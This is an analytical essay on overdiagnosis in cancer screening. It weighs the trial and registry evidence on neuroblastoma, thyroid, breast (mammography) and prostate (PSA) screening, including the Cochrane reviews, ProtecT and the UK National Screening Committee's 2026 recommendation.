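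Osaka prefecture also tried screening at 18 months, between 2004 and 2017. *Results of mass screening for neuroblastoma in 18-month-old infants in Osaka area* (Yamamichi, Oue and colleagues, 2021) reports that 85 of 142,423 children tested positive and 14 had neuroblastoma. Twelve of these tumours were very low risk and two were high risk, so screening when children were a year older had not solved the problem of overdiagnosis. There was no control group, so it's unclear whether early detection helped even the two children with high-risk tumours.

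### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. Alongside the official tests, clinics offered cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid, a gland in the neck that the programme did not cover. The rate of thyroid cancer rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012, according to *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*.

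*Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) attributed the surge to screening. Regions that screened more people diagnosed more thyroid cancer, as *A decade of thyroidology* recounts, while mortality remained low and unchanged. In a commentary quoted by MinnPost (2014), Welch argued that if screening had been saving lives, deaths would have fallen or risen more slowly.

The harm came from surgery, after which most patients must take thyroid hormone for the rest of their lives. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes Ahn and colleagues' figures from insurance claims for more than 15,000 operations. In 11% of patients, the glands that regulate calcium no longer worked properly, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

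The later fall in diagnoses suggests that screening, rather than a real increase in thyroid cancer, caused the earlier rise. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, which adjusts for age differently, reports that incidence fell from 115.0 per 100,000 in 2012 to 63.5 in 2015, with no matching change in mortality. A real epidemic of a slow cancer is unlikely to shrink by 45% in three years, but diagnoses can fall that fast when doctors do fewer scans. If the cancer really had become more common, screening would also have had to prevent just enough deaths to keep mortality level, which would be quite a coincidence. High-income Koreans had more screening, more diagnoses and more surgical complications, while mortality was higher among people on low incomes.

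The Korean evidence is harder to interpret than the neuroblastoma studies because there was no control group. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* reports that mortality has declined slowly since the early 2000s, so screening or better treatment may have helped somewhat. Diagnoses also began to fall two years before the public debate of 2014, so the debate can't have caused the initial drop.

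More worryingly, *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, a study of 434,228 patients, found that mortality was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018. The researchers ask whether doctors have been overlooking high-risk patients. If the rate refers to deaths among diagnosed patients, it would rise anyway as doctors found fewer harmless tumours. Deaths per head of population are a better guide, and they need to be tracked for longer than the three years after 2012.

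### When the patient dies of something else

Many of the neuroblastomas were harmless because they would have disappeared. Overdiagnosis is harder to judge when a tumour is growing but the patient dies of something else. Suppose screening finds a tumour in a 78-year-old woman that would cause symptoms when she is 86. She has surgery and dies of a stroke at 83. By the usual definition, she was overdiagnosed. If she had lived to 90, finding the same tumour would have counted as early diagnosis, and the surgery might have saved her life.

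Whether a cancer is overdiagnosed depends on how long the patient lives as well as on the tumour. Suppose a test finds every tumour exactly five years before it causes symptoms, and no tumour ever stops growing. Among 50-year-olds with a 0.3% risk of dying each year, about 1.5% of detected cases would still be overdiagnosed, because those patients would die of other causes within the five years. Among 80-year-olds with a 6% yearly risk, about 27% would be overdiagnosed.

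On this definition, a woman killed by a bus a week after her biopsy was overdiagnosed too, even though her doctor gave her good advice. The term describes what happened to her and doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake. An honest account of the programme has to include her because she bore the burden of the diagnosis and gained nothing from it.

The remedy for overdiagnosis depends on its cause. Infants rarely die of other causes within a few years, so neuroblastoma screening could have avoided most of its overdiagnosis only with a test that distinguished dangerous tumours from harmless ones. For older people, a health service can reduce overdiagnosis more simply, by not inviting those who probably won't live long enough to benefit.

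## Mammography: the dispute over deaths prevented and cancers overdiagnosed

Mammography, unlike the infant urine test, probably prevents some deaths. Since 1963, investigators in the United States, Sweden, Canada and Britain have enrolled about 650,000 women in eight large randomised trials. Reviewers who have read the same trial reports still disagree about how many deaths screening prevents and how many women it turns into cancer patients without benefiting them.

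### The Swedish trials and the Cochrane review

The best-known evidence for mammography comes from the Swedish Two-County trial, which began in the late 1970s. The investigators divided two counties into 45 areas and chose at random which areas would invite women to screening. Women aged 50 to 74 had a mammogram every 33 months, and women in their forties every 24 months. *A plea for more careful scholarship in reviewing evidence* (Duffy, Tabar and colleagues, 2023) reports that breast cancer deaths were about 30% lower in the invited areas. Sweden also ran trials in Malmö, Stockholm and Gothenburg.

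Gøtzsche and Jørgensen (2013), in *Screening for breast cancer with mammography*, reviewed the trials for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They judged that only the Malmö, Canadian and UK Age trials had randomised women adequately. In those three, breast cancer deaths after 13 years were 10% lower among women invited to screening, with a confidence interval from 21% lower to 2% higher. Deaths were 25% lower in the other four trials they included, one of which was Two-County, and 19% lower across all seven. They excluded an eighth trial, in Edinburgh, because 53% of its invited women but only 26% of its controls belonged to the highest socioeconomic group.

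The three trusted trials don't show that mammography fails, since their confidence interval includes a one-fifth reduction in deaths. But chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the two sets of trials only about one time in 30, so the gap probably has another cause. Either the weaker trials overstate the benefit or one of the trusted trials understates it.

Gøtzsche and Jørgensen complain that the Two-County investigators never published in detail how they drew the areas in one of the counties, and that the number of women in the trial changes from paper to paper. In that county, the invited group shrank from 39,051 women in a 1985 report to 38,589 in 1989. Duffy and colleagues, some of whom ran the trial, reply that they could not remove women who had already had breast cancer from the totals until they had access to the national cancer registry. They had always left those women's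 deaths out of the count, so the result hardly changed. Another supposed inconsistency, 22 deaths in one paper and 26 in a later one, came from four more years of follow-up. A reanalysis that allowed for the randomisation of whole areas also found about the same reduction in deaths. It impressed even Anthony Miller, who led the Canadian trial and doubted the value of screening.

These replies answer most of the questions about the arithmetic. They don't supply the missing details of the randomisation, but missing details in a report from the 1980s are weak evidence that the trial went wrong.

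### The Canadian trial

The Canadian investigators recruited 89,835 volunteers aged 40 to 59, starting in 1980. Nurses, or doctors in Quebec, first examined each woman's breasts by hand. Coordinators then assigned half the women to annual mammograms, usually five. *Twenty five year follow-up for breast cancer incidence and mortality* (Miller, Wall and colleagues, 2014) reports 500 deaths from breast cancer in the mammography group and 505 in the control group.

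Survival rates were misleading here too. Of the women diagnosed with cancer during the screening years, 70.6% in the mammography group survived for 25 years, against 62.8% in the control group.

Trained staff screened the controls in their fifties by physical examination every year, so for that age group the trial measured what mammography adds to a careful examination by hand.

Critics' more serious complaint is that staff at some centres preferentially put women with symptoms into the mammography group. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* cites eyewitnesses who say this happened. Staff could have done it because 14 of the 15 centres examined women before assigning them. A few dozen such women would be enough to distort the death count, since many of them already had advanced cancer.

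In the trial's defense, *Rational and Irrational Issues in Breast Cancer Screening* maintains that the coordinators didn't know the examination results. According to Duffy and colleagues, independent reviewers who examined the allocation lists in the 1990s found altered entries but thought these could not have changed the result much. Miller and colleagues add that the two groups developed breast cancer at almost the same rate after screening ended (5.8% and 5.9%), so their underlying risk must have been similar. The similar rates are good evidence against large-scale tampering, but they don't rule out the transfer of a few women with lumps, which would barely affect the average risk of 45,000 women.

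Miller and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the cancers diagnosed in the first round, where any tampering would have had its effect. Deaths were then 10% lower in the mammography group, with a confidence interval from 31% lower to 16% higher. This exclusion somewhat favours mammography, because the first mammogram finds tumours that would be diagnosed and counted in later years in the control group. Even so, the interval includes the Swedish result. The Canadian trial is poor evidence for mammography but can't rule out a benefit.

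### The UK Age trial

Both sides have fewer complaints about the UK Age trial, which tested annual mammograms for women in their forties. Between 1991 and 1997 the investigators individually randomised women aged 39 to 41, with two controls for each invited woman, and told the controls nothing about the trial. The final results, published in 2020, showed about a quarter fewer breast cancer deaths in the invited group during the first ten years and no clear further reduction after that. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen had only earlier results. The final ones make it harder to argue that the benefit disappears in well-randomised trials, although few women die of breast cancer at that age, so the reduction amounts to a small number of deaths.

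### Two reviews on a common base

In 2012 the British government's cancer director and the charity Cancer Research UK asked an independent panel led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot to settle the dispute. The panel estimated that invitation to screening reduces breast cancer deaths by 20%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 27%, according to AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening* (2012). Gøtzsche and Jørgensen assumed a 15% reduction. These relative reductions are similar, but the reviews' absolute numbers differ widely.

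| Per 10,000 women invited | Gøtzsche and Jørgensen (10 years of screening) | UK panel (20 years of screening) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer deaths expected without screening | 33 | 213 |
| Assumed reduction | 15% | 20% |
| Deaths prevented | 5 | 43 |
| Women overdiagnosed | 50 | 129 |
| Overdiagnosed per death prevented | 10 | 3 |

The first row accounts for most of the gap. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen's figure of 33 deaths follows from their other two figures, since 5 is 15% of 33. Dibden, Parmar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term effectiveness and overdiagnosis in the NHS breast screening programme* that the panel's 213 are the deaths expected between the ages of 55 and 79.

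If a second decade of invitations doubled Gøtzsche and Jørgensen's figures, 20 years of screening would overdiagnose 100 women and prevent 10 deaths. The reviews' estimates of overdiagnosis would then be close, but their estimates of deaths prevented would still differ fourfold. For a woman deciding at 50 whether to attend until 70, the longer count is more useful, because a tumour found at 60 might not have killed her until 75. But the panel had to assume that the 20% reduction holds throughout those 25 years, which is longer than the trials had usually measured it.

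The panel recommended that the British programme continue and estimated a woman's chance of overdiagnosis at about 1%. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen stress the harm to women who would never have had a diagnosis without screening. They also think the trials misclassified some causes of death in a way that favoured screening.

### Why overdiagnosis estimates run from 0% to 54%

Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022) report in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* that published estimates of overdiagnosis range from 0% to 54%. They attribute the spread to differences in definition, setting and method. The choice of denominator, which also mattered for neuroblastoma, can alone produce nearly all of it. In the Canadian trial, the mammography group had 142 more invasive cancers than the controls when screening stopped. The excess shrank as the controls' tumours were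 diagnosed, and after 15 years it settled at 106, all of which Miller and colleagues count as overdiagnosed.

| The 106 extra cancers as a share of | Overdiagnosis |
|---|---|
| Cancers found by mammography alone (212) | 50% |
| All cancers found at screening (484) | 22% |
| All cancers diagnosed in the mammography group during the screening years (666) | 16% |
| All cancers diagnosed in that group over 25 years (3,250) | 3% |

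All four percentages describe the same women, about one for every 424 who had mammograms.

Any tampering with the randomisation would also have inflated the excess of 106 cancers. Suppose staff moved 20 women with cancer from the control group to the mammography group. One group would lose 20 cancers and the other would gain 20, creating a permanent excess of 40 unrelated to screening. Critics who reject the trial's finding on deaths therefore have reason to doubt its finding on overdiagnosis, and supporters can't treat the two findings as independent. The same doubt applies to the UK panel's estimate, which relies on three trials that did not invite the controls to screening at the end. Two of the three are the Canadian trial's separate studies of women in their forties and fifties.

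Three prominent estimates use different evidence:

| | Evidence | Denominator | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK panel | Randomised trials | Cancers diagnosed in invited women during the screening years | 19% |
| Ryser and colleagues | Model fitted to American screening records | Cancers found at screening | 15.4% (9.4–26.5%) |
| Blyuss and colleagues | Comparison of English women with and without cancer | Cancers found at screening | 3.7% (0.8–17.4%) |

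The panel's denominator includes cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which can't be overdiagnosed. If screening finds about three quarters of the total, the panel's 19% overdiagnosis estimate corresponds to roughly 26% of cancers found at screening. Over a longer period, the panel's estimate falls to 11% of all cancers.

Ryser and colleagues used the records of 35,986 American women, with 718 breast cancers among them. They used the number of cancers that appeared at each screening round and between rounds to estimate how long tumours stay symptomless and how many never progress. They used life tables to estimate how many women would die of something else before a tumour caused symptoms. For mammograms every two years from age 50 to 74, they estimated that 15.4% of the cancers found were overdiagnosed. This included 6.1% that would never progress and 9.3% that were growing in women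 who would die of other causes before having symptoms. The overdiagnosed share rose from 11.5% at the first screen to 23.6% at the last.

The share of tumours that never progress is hard to estimate from the records. Ryser and colleagues put it at 4.5% of all symptomless cancers, with an uncertainty interval of 0.1% to 14.8%. Half of the women had only one mammogram, which makes it hard to learn how slow tumours develop over decades.

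*A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme* (Blyuss, Dibden et al., 2022) compared the screening histories of 57,493 English women who had breast cancer with those of 105,653 who did not. Compared with an unscreened woman, a woman's odds of a breast cancer diagnosis were 2.3 times as high in the year after a mammogram. They were 0.4 times as high in the second year, because screening had already found many of the tumours, and returned to normal after about seven years. The study added up the surpluses and deficits in diagnoses from age 50 to 77 and counted the net surplus as overdiagnosis.

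Their result depends on a small correction. Women whose last mammogram was more than nine years earlier had 5% higher odds of breast cancer than women who had never attended. Screening can hardly cause extra diagnoses so long afterwards, so Blyuss and colleagues concluded that the women who attend have a higher risk to begin with, and they divided all their odds by 1.05. Without the correction, 9.5% of cancers found at screening were overdiagnosed instead of 3.7%. But the 5% could itself be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 1% lower to 11% higher. (The yearly rates in their own table add up to an excess of 225 cancers per 100,000 women, not the published 261. That would make the estimate 3.2%, a trivial change beside this uncertainty.)

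The American and English intervals overlap between about 9% and 17%, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. The programmes also differ, in that English women have a mammogram every three years and stop at 70, before the ages at which Ryser and colleagues estimate the most overdiagnosis. A figure near zero would require every correction to err in the same direction, and a figure of 50% applies only to tumours that nobody could feel.

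### Ductal carcinoma in situ

Estimates also depend on whether they include ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill a milk duct but have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Fewer than half of these lesions would become invasive, according to studies that Gøtzsche and Jørgensen cite. DCIS made up 21% of the breast cancers of known type in Ryser and colleagues' data. The Canadian count of 106 covers only invasive cancers, so it leaves out DCIS, the kind of tumour most likely to be harmless.

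*Prevalence of incidental breast cancer and precursor lesions in autopsy studies* estimates that about 9% of women have undetected in-situ cancer, but only about 2% of women ever receive that diagnosis. A more sensitive mammogram could therefore find many more lesions without finding any more of the dangerous ones.

Doctors treat DCIS because a pathologist can't reliably tell which lesions will spread. The usual treatment is surgery, often with radiotherapy or drugs. In the trials, the screened groups had 31% more breast operations than the controls and 20% more mastectomies, although some advocates of screening have hoped that early detection would spare women larger operations. The UK panel asked for trials of how to treat DCIS found by screening. If doctors could safely monitor low-risk lesions, fewer women would have mastectomies.

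### Does better treatment make screening less useful?

Most of the trials began before modern drug treatment for breast cancer. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen argue that screening prevents fewer deaths today because doctors can now cure many women whose tumours are found as lumps. Miller and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to countries where drug treatment after surgery is freely available.

By the panel's figures, 213 of 10,000 women would die of breast cancer without screening, and screening prevents 43 of those deaths. If better treatment cut the 213 by a third, the same 20% reduction would prevent only 28. Screening would still overdiagnose 129 women, so the number overdiagnosed per death prevented would rise from 3 to between 4 and 5. The relative reduction might also fall if new drugs save the same patients screening would have saved.

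Supporters of screening reply that the relative reduction has not fallen. Dibden and colleagues followed 2.5 million women in England and Wales for up to 33 years, until 2020. Screening reached different areas at different times, so the researchers could compare women before and after their first invitation. Invitation was associated with 28% fewer breast cancer deaths, and attendance with only 2–4% more diagnoses.

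This study is very large but not randomised. The uninvited women were observed around 1990 and the invited women around 2005, when treatment was better. Correcting for this and for the women's ages, as Dibden and colleagues had to, raised the reduction from 13% to 28%. Other summaries of observational studies disagree. *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* gives reductions of 20–28% among invited women, while *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* (Løberg, Lousdal and colleagues, 2015) puts recent pooled estimates at 13–17%.

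Even a steady relative reduction wouldn't fully answer the argument about treatment. Dibden and colleagues calculate that a health service must invite 168 women to prevent one death, compared with the panel's 235. But they apply their 28% reduction to the panel's old figure of 213 expected deaths. If better treatment has since cut expected deaths by a third, the service would have to invite about 250 women to prevent one death.

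### WISDOM and MASAI

No ethics committee would now readily approve a large trial that denied mammograms to women in their fifties. Recent trials instead compare one way of screening with another.

WISDOM, an American trial, randomised 28,372 women to annual mammograms or to a schedule based on estimated risk, with fewer mammograms for women at low risk and more for those at high risk. Fewer women in the risk-based group developed advanced cancer, although the investigators had set out only to show that the number would not be materially higher. On this evidence, giving low-risk women fewer mammograms seems safe. The investigators had also hoped that the risk-based schedule would reduce the overall number of biopsies, but it did not.

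MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, tested software that helps radiologists read mammograms. Its full results appeared in January 2026. The software group had no more interval cancers, meaning tumours that surface between screening rounds, than the group screened in the usual way, with two radiologists reading each mammogram. Screening with the software also found more cancers, but this result is ambiguous on its own because some of the extra tumours may be harmless. The count of interval cancers is more informative because an overdiagnosed tumour would never surface without screening.

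Neither trial can show how many deaths screening prevents, because everyone in both trials was offered mammograms. They are also unlikely to show which form of screening prevents more deaths. At the risk implied by Gøtzsche and Jørgensen's figures, each half of WISDOM would have about 47 breast cancer deaths in ten years. A 20% reduction would mean about nine fewer deaths, a difference that chance could easily produce.

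### Who gets a mammogram now

In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American doctors on prevention, lowered its recommended starting age for mammograms from 50 to 40. It recommends one every two years until 74. The British programme invites women every three years between 50 and 70. A woman who follows the American advice has 18 mammograms in her lifetime, and one who accepts every British invitation has about seven.

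The eleven extra mammograms fall partly in a woman's forties, when she is unlikely to die of breast cancer, and partly in her early seventies, when overdiagnosis is most common. The UK Age trial gives some support for starting at 40, but there is little randomised evidence for screening above 70. England has been randomising women aged 47 to 49 and 71 to 73 to an extra invitation or none, to test both ends of its age range. When Gøtzsche and Jørgensen described this trial in 2013, its investigators aimed to include three million women and expected to continue until the end of 2026.

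## PSA testing: how treatment decides whether a test harms

As with ductal carcinoma in situ, doctors can't reliably tell which prostate cancers are dangerous, but they now regularly check many of the mildest tumours instead of treating them. The initial blood test hasn't changed, so prostate screening shows how much of a test's harm depends on the treatment that follows.

### What the test measures

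The prostate, a gland below the bladder, normally makes prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and some of it gets into the blood. Cancer can raise the blood level, but so can age, harmless enlargement of the gland, a urine infection or recent ejaculation. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers in the four UK countries on screening. According to its *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026), 72% of men with a raised level don't have cancer. About 15% of men who do have prostate cancer may get a normal result.

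Many prostate cancers are harmless because they grow slowly and appear late in life. Men aged 75 and over account for about three quarters of British deaths from the disease, so a man diagnosed at 60 often has 15 years or more in which he may die of something else first. The PSA level can't distinguish harmless tumours from aggressive ones. A biopsy does better, because a pathologist can grade the cells from group 1 (mildest) to group 5, but even some high-grade tumours never progress.

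### Three trials of PSA screening

The American trial, PLCO, found no benefit from screening but could not rule one out. Its screened group had 1.15 times as many prostate cancer deaths as its control group, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.54, according to Cochrane's *Is a blood test (PSA) an effective screening method for prostate cancer?*. Most of the control men also had PSA tests, as the first section described, and the interval is wide enough to include a 14% reduction in deaths.

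CAP, a British trial, invited men to a single PSA test, and only 36% took it. After 15 years, the invited group had 9 fewer prostate cancer deaths per 10,000 men than the uninvited group. The first section's rough correction for attendance gives about 25 fewer deaths per 10,000 men tested, so poor attendance is probably a large part of why CAP's effect was so small.

The European trial, ERSPC, tested men repeatedly. Its main analysis covers 162,236 men in eight countries who were 55 to 69 when they joined. Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025) report that after a median of 23 years, the death rate from prostate cancer was 13% lower among men invited for testing than among men who were not (confidence interval 5% to 20%). The table also includes the trial's first results, from 2009.

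| Median follow-up | Deaths prevented per 10,000 men invited | Men invited per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 7 | about 1,400 |
| 16 years | 16 | 628 |
| 23 years | 22 | 456 |

The number of extra diagnoses per death prevented also fell, from 18 at 16 years of follow-up to 12 at 23 years. The absolute benefit grew because more of the men had reached the age at which prostate cancer kills, though screening was no more effective in relative terms.

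### Harm now, benefit later

About two thirds of the deaths that screening had prevented in the ERSPC trial by year 23 would have happened after year nine. The harms come much sooner. Men have the biopsy within weeks or months of the blood test, and side effects can begin within two weeks of starting treatment. According to the UK committee, 66% of men have moderate or severe erectile dysfunction six months after surgery, and 19% have moderate or severe urinary incontinence. After radiotherapy the figures are 48% and 6%. Many men improve, but six years after treatment 36–50% still have erection problems and 5–13% can't control their urine.

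A health service that judged the European programme after nine years would have seen many of these injuries and only a third of the eventual benefit. The programme looks better after a longer wait, but a man of 78 who is likely to die within ten years would face the risks of treatment at once and probably wouldn't live to see the benefit. A man of 55 has time to benefit, though he would also live longer with any side effects.

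### Why Cochrane changed its conclusion

In 2013, Cochrane's reviewers pooled five trials and found no effect of PSA screening on prostate cancer deaths (risk ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.17). The May 2026 update, *Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test for prostate cancer screening* (Franco, Hwang and Jung, 2026), concludes with moderate certainty that screening reduces these deaths by about 2 per 1,000 men (rate ratio 0.87). Cochrane's summary also reports 36 more diagnoses per 1,000.

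Cochrane's news release *Screening modestly reduces prostate cancer deaths* attributes the change in its conclusion mostly to longer follow-up. That can't be the whole explanation, because ERSPC already showed a 16% reduction in the 2013 review. In 2013 the reviewers averaged ERSPC with PLCO and three weaker trials. In 2026 they took their main estimate from ERSPC alone, since they had less confidence in the others. This seems the better choice, given how many men in PLCO's control group had the test, but it makes the new conclusion depend on one trial.

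The figure of 36 extra diagnoses may be too high. Roobol and colleagues report 12 extra diagnoses per death prevented, which is about 26 per 1,000 men. The reviewers probably applied ERSPC's 30% increase to an assumed starting rate of 120 diagnoses per 1,000, instead of subtracting one group's total from the other's. Not all the extra cases are overdiagnosed, either. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to updated Cochrane review*, the biostatistician Adam Brentnall points out that the median follow-up since the last screening test was only eight years, so diagnoses in the control group may not have caught up yet.

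### ProtecT: surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring

Screening trials can't show which treatment is best for the tumours that screening finds. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) studied this in ProtecT, a British trial, and published the results in *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*. Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 had a PSA test. Doctors diagnosed localised cancer in 2,664 of them, and 1,643 joined the trial, which randomly assigned them to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* gives the results after a median of 15 years:

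| | Monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |

Few men died of prostate cancer whichever treatment they got, and chance could easily explain the differences in deaths. But with so few deaths, the results are also compatible, by a rough calculation, with surgery preventing up to 3 deaths per 100 men compared with monitoring. The cancer also spread in about twice as many of the monitored men as of those who had surgery. Hamdy told Medical Xpress (2023) that the researchers had seen this difference at ten years and expected it to affect survival by year 15, but it didn't. It could still affect survival later, and bone metastases can be very painful even if they don't kill.

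The finding that screening prevents deaths is compatible with the finding that treating the tumours at once makes little difference, because the two trials made different comparisons. ERSPC compared screening with no screening. ProtecT compared immediate treatment with monitoring in men who all knew they had cancer, and doctors could treat a monitored man if his tumour grew. Of the monitored men with the mildest grade, 61% switched to surgery or radiotherapy within 15 years. Screening probably prevents deaths mostly among the minority of men with aggressive tumours, who would otherwise have learned of them too late.

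Side effects differed much more between the treatment groups than deaths did. *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* reports that surgery did the most damage to continence and sexual function, while radiotherapy affected sexual function and the bowel. Yet *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, 2023) found similar scores for general quality of life in all three groups between years 7 and 12. Perhaps the men had adapted to their side effects, which would make overtreatment less harmful than it sounds. But general questionnaires may instead be bad at picking up sexual problems and leaking urine.

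### The same blood test with gentler treatment

The UK National Screening Committee, working with Cancer Research UK, has estimated what would happen if 1,000 men aged 50 to 60 had PSA screening today. Around 100 would have a raised PSA level, 34 of them would have a suspicious MRI scan followed by a biopsy, and 28 would learn that they had cancer. Screening would save up to 2 lives. Up to 20 men would be overdiagnosed, and 12 of those 20 would have treatment they didn't need.

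The committee also estimates that five years after surgery about 50% of men have erection problems and almost 20% leak urine. Suppose that every overdiagnosed man who has treatment chooses surgery. The harm then depends on how many of the 20 have it:

| Overdiagnosed men who have surgery | With erection problems | Leaking urine |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 12 (the committee's estimate) | 6 | 2 |
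| 2 | 1 | fewer than 1 |

The blood test and the 28 diagnoses are identical in every row. The lives saved are too, provided that doctors notice in time when a monitored tumour becomes dangerous. (Some of these men would have developed the same problems through ageing, so the table somewhat overstates the harm from surgery.)

Active surveillance is the organised form of this monitoring. In the pathway the committee modelled, a man has a PSA test every three or four months in the first year, a rectal examination after 12 months and an MRI scan after 12 to 18 months. After two years, he has a PSA test every six months and an examination every year. If the tumour grows or looks more aggressive, he can still have surgery or radiotherapy.

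Surveillance is now the usual choice for low-risk tumours. The share of British men with low-risk disease who had surgery or radiotherapy fell from 16% in 2018–19 to 7% in the latest national audit, according to Prostate Cancer Research (2026), a charity that campaigns for screening. In the United States, about 60% of low-risk patients chose surveillance by 2023. Surveillance can still do harm, since some men find it hard to live with an untreated cancer and have it removed out of anxiety. ProtecT monitored patients mainly with PSA tests and did no MRI scans at the start, so its results may not apply to current surveillance. More than a third of its patients had intermediate- or high-risk tumours, for which doctors would be less likely to recommend surveillance.

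MRI reduces harm at an earlier stage. Doctors used to send men with a raised PSA level straight to biopsy, which is painful and can cause infection. On the committee's figures, scanning them first spares two thirds of them a biopsy. Of every 100 men with a raised level, 28 have cancer, compared with 28 of the 34 who still have a biopsy after the scan, so the positive predictive value rises from 28% to 82%. Prostate Cancer UK's *Tens of thousands fewer men face harm in prostate cancer diagnosis* credits MRI and a safer biopsy technique with 55% fewer cases of sepsis and 77% fewer diagnoses of cancers that are very unlikely to spread. The charity helped to promote these techniques, but the direction of the effect is plausible. MRI can't help men who have cancer but a normal PSA level, because they never get a scan.

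In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised doctors not to offer PSA screening, giving it a grade of D. In 2018 it raised the grade to C for men aged 55 to 69, leaving the decision to each man after a talk with his doctor, and kept the D for men aged 70 and over. It cited ERSPC's longer follow-up and the wider use of active surveillance as reasons for the higher grade.

### The British recommendation

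The UK committee asks whether a whole programme, from invitation to treatment, would do more good than harm at reasonable cost. It commissioned a model from the University of Sheffield that simulates how prostate cancers begin, grow and are detected under different screening schedules. The model, which included MRI before biopsy, predicted that half of the cancers found in men screened at 60 would be overdiagnosed.

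In November 2025, the UK National Screening Committee proposed a PSA test every two years for men aged 45 to 61 with a harmful variant of the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene (*UK NSC opens consultation on draft prostate cancer screening recommendation*, 2025). Its final recommendation, published in May 2026, covers only men with a BRCA2 variant who also have a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer. New studies had suggested that BRCA1 adds much less risk. Ministers have accepted the recommendation for England, according to Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men* (2026).

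LBC's *Health chiefs reject calls for mass prostate cancer screening for all men* reports that between 21 and 35 of every 100 men with a BRCA2 variant develop prostate cancer before age 80. Their tumours tend to appear earlier and be more aggressive. In the second section's formula, prevalence is higher for this group, and screening probably helps a larger share of the men whose cancer it finds. A family history without the variant was not enough to justify screening. About a third of all men have a relative who has had breast, ovarian or prostate cancer, and the model predicted about as much overdiagnosis from screening them as from screening everyone.

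The committee could not reach a decision about screening Black men, whose lifetime risk of a diagnosis is about twice that of White men. The large trials included too few Black men to show whether their tumours also progress differently. The committee distinguishes this lack of evidence from its judgement that screening the general population would probably do more harm than good.

### Why the committee sounded so different from Cochrane

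Two weeks after Cochrane announced that screening prevents deaths, the committee published its refusal to offer it to most men. The two hardly disagree about the trials, since the committee also accepts ERSPC's reduction of about 2 deaths per 1,000. But Franco and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of screening for Cochrane, and those trials had collected little information on incontinence, impotence or complications of biopsy. The committee took its estimates of harm from other sources, including ProtecT and a survey of NHS cancer patients. The Cochrane review sounds more favourable because it found a benefit but had few data on harm.

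They were also considering different decisions. Franco said the findings were "not a blanket endorsement of universal screening" and that each man should decide with his doctor. A man who cares much more about avoiding death from cancer than about his sex life may reasonably want the test. But a national programme would invite every man in an age group, including many who would weigh the outcomes differently.

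The committee's wording is not always clear, however. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC draft minutes March 2026* (2026) record that screening the general population "did not do more good than harm" at the cost threshold the health service uses. The model used a threshold of £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year. A programme can improve people's health on balance and still be too expensive to meet that threshold, so failing it could mean net harm or merely poor value for money.

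### The critics' case

The most important technical criticism is that the committee's draft model greatly overestimated overdiagnosis. Brentnall, who sits on the committee's own research and methodology group, makes this criticism in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to final recommendation from the UK National Screening Committee*. For a single test, the model put overdiagnosis at 28% of detected cancers at age 50 and 82% at age 70. *Evaluating the impact of age on prostate cancer overdiagnosis* (Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues, 2026) used CAP's data instead and estimated 16% and 32%. If 16% is right, 4 or 5 of the 28 men in the committee's example were overdiagnosed, not 20.

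Part of this gap arises because the two sides count different things. Brentnall and colleagues estimate how many of the cancers would have gone undiagnosed for 15 years without the screening test. But many British men ask their family doctor for a PSA test, so a harmless tumour may well be found anyway. Such a tumour would count as overdiagnosed in the committee's example, because it would never have hurt the patient, but not in the CAP analysis. The committee's figure of 20 also depends partly on the opinion of clinical experts. It amounts to 71% of detected cancers, while the committee's own model predicted 50% for men of 60. The true share of harmless tumours probably lies between Brentnall's figure and the committee's.

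Critics also object to the model's baseline. The model added organised screening to existing testing, although the committee admits that nobody knows how much of that testing involves men without symptoms. PSA testing is most common among men over 70, who are the most likely to be overdiagnosed and the least likely to benefit. Brentnall argues that a programme for younger men could do less harm than the present arrangement if doctors stopped testing older men without symptoms. The argument is strong, but it depends on older men giving up a test they can now get on request.

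A review that Prostate Cancer Research commissioned from health economists in York also found structural failings in the draft model. The committee replies that critics often mistook overdiagnosis for one of the model's assumptions, when it was a prediction, and that the model almost exactly reproduced ERSPC's results at 23 years. That match is reassuring about the totals, but it doesn't answer Brentnall's complaint that the draft model misjudged how British cases and deaths vary with age, because errors at different ages can cancel out.

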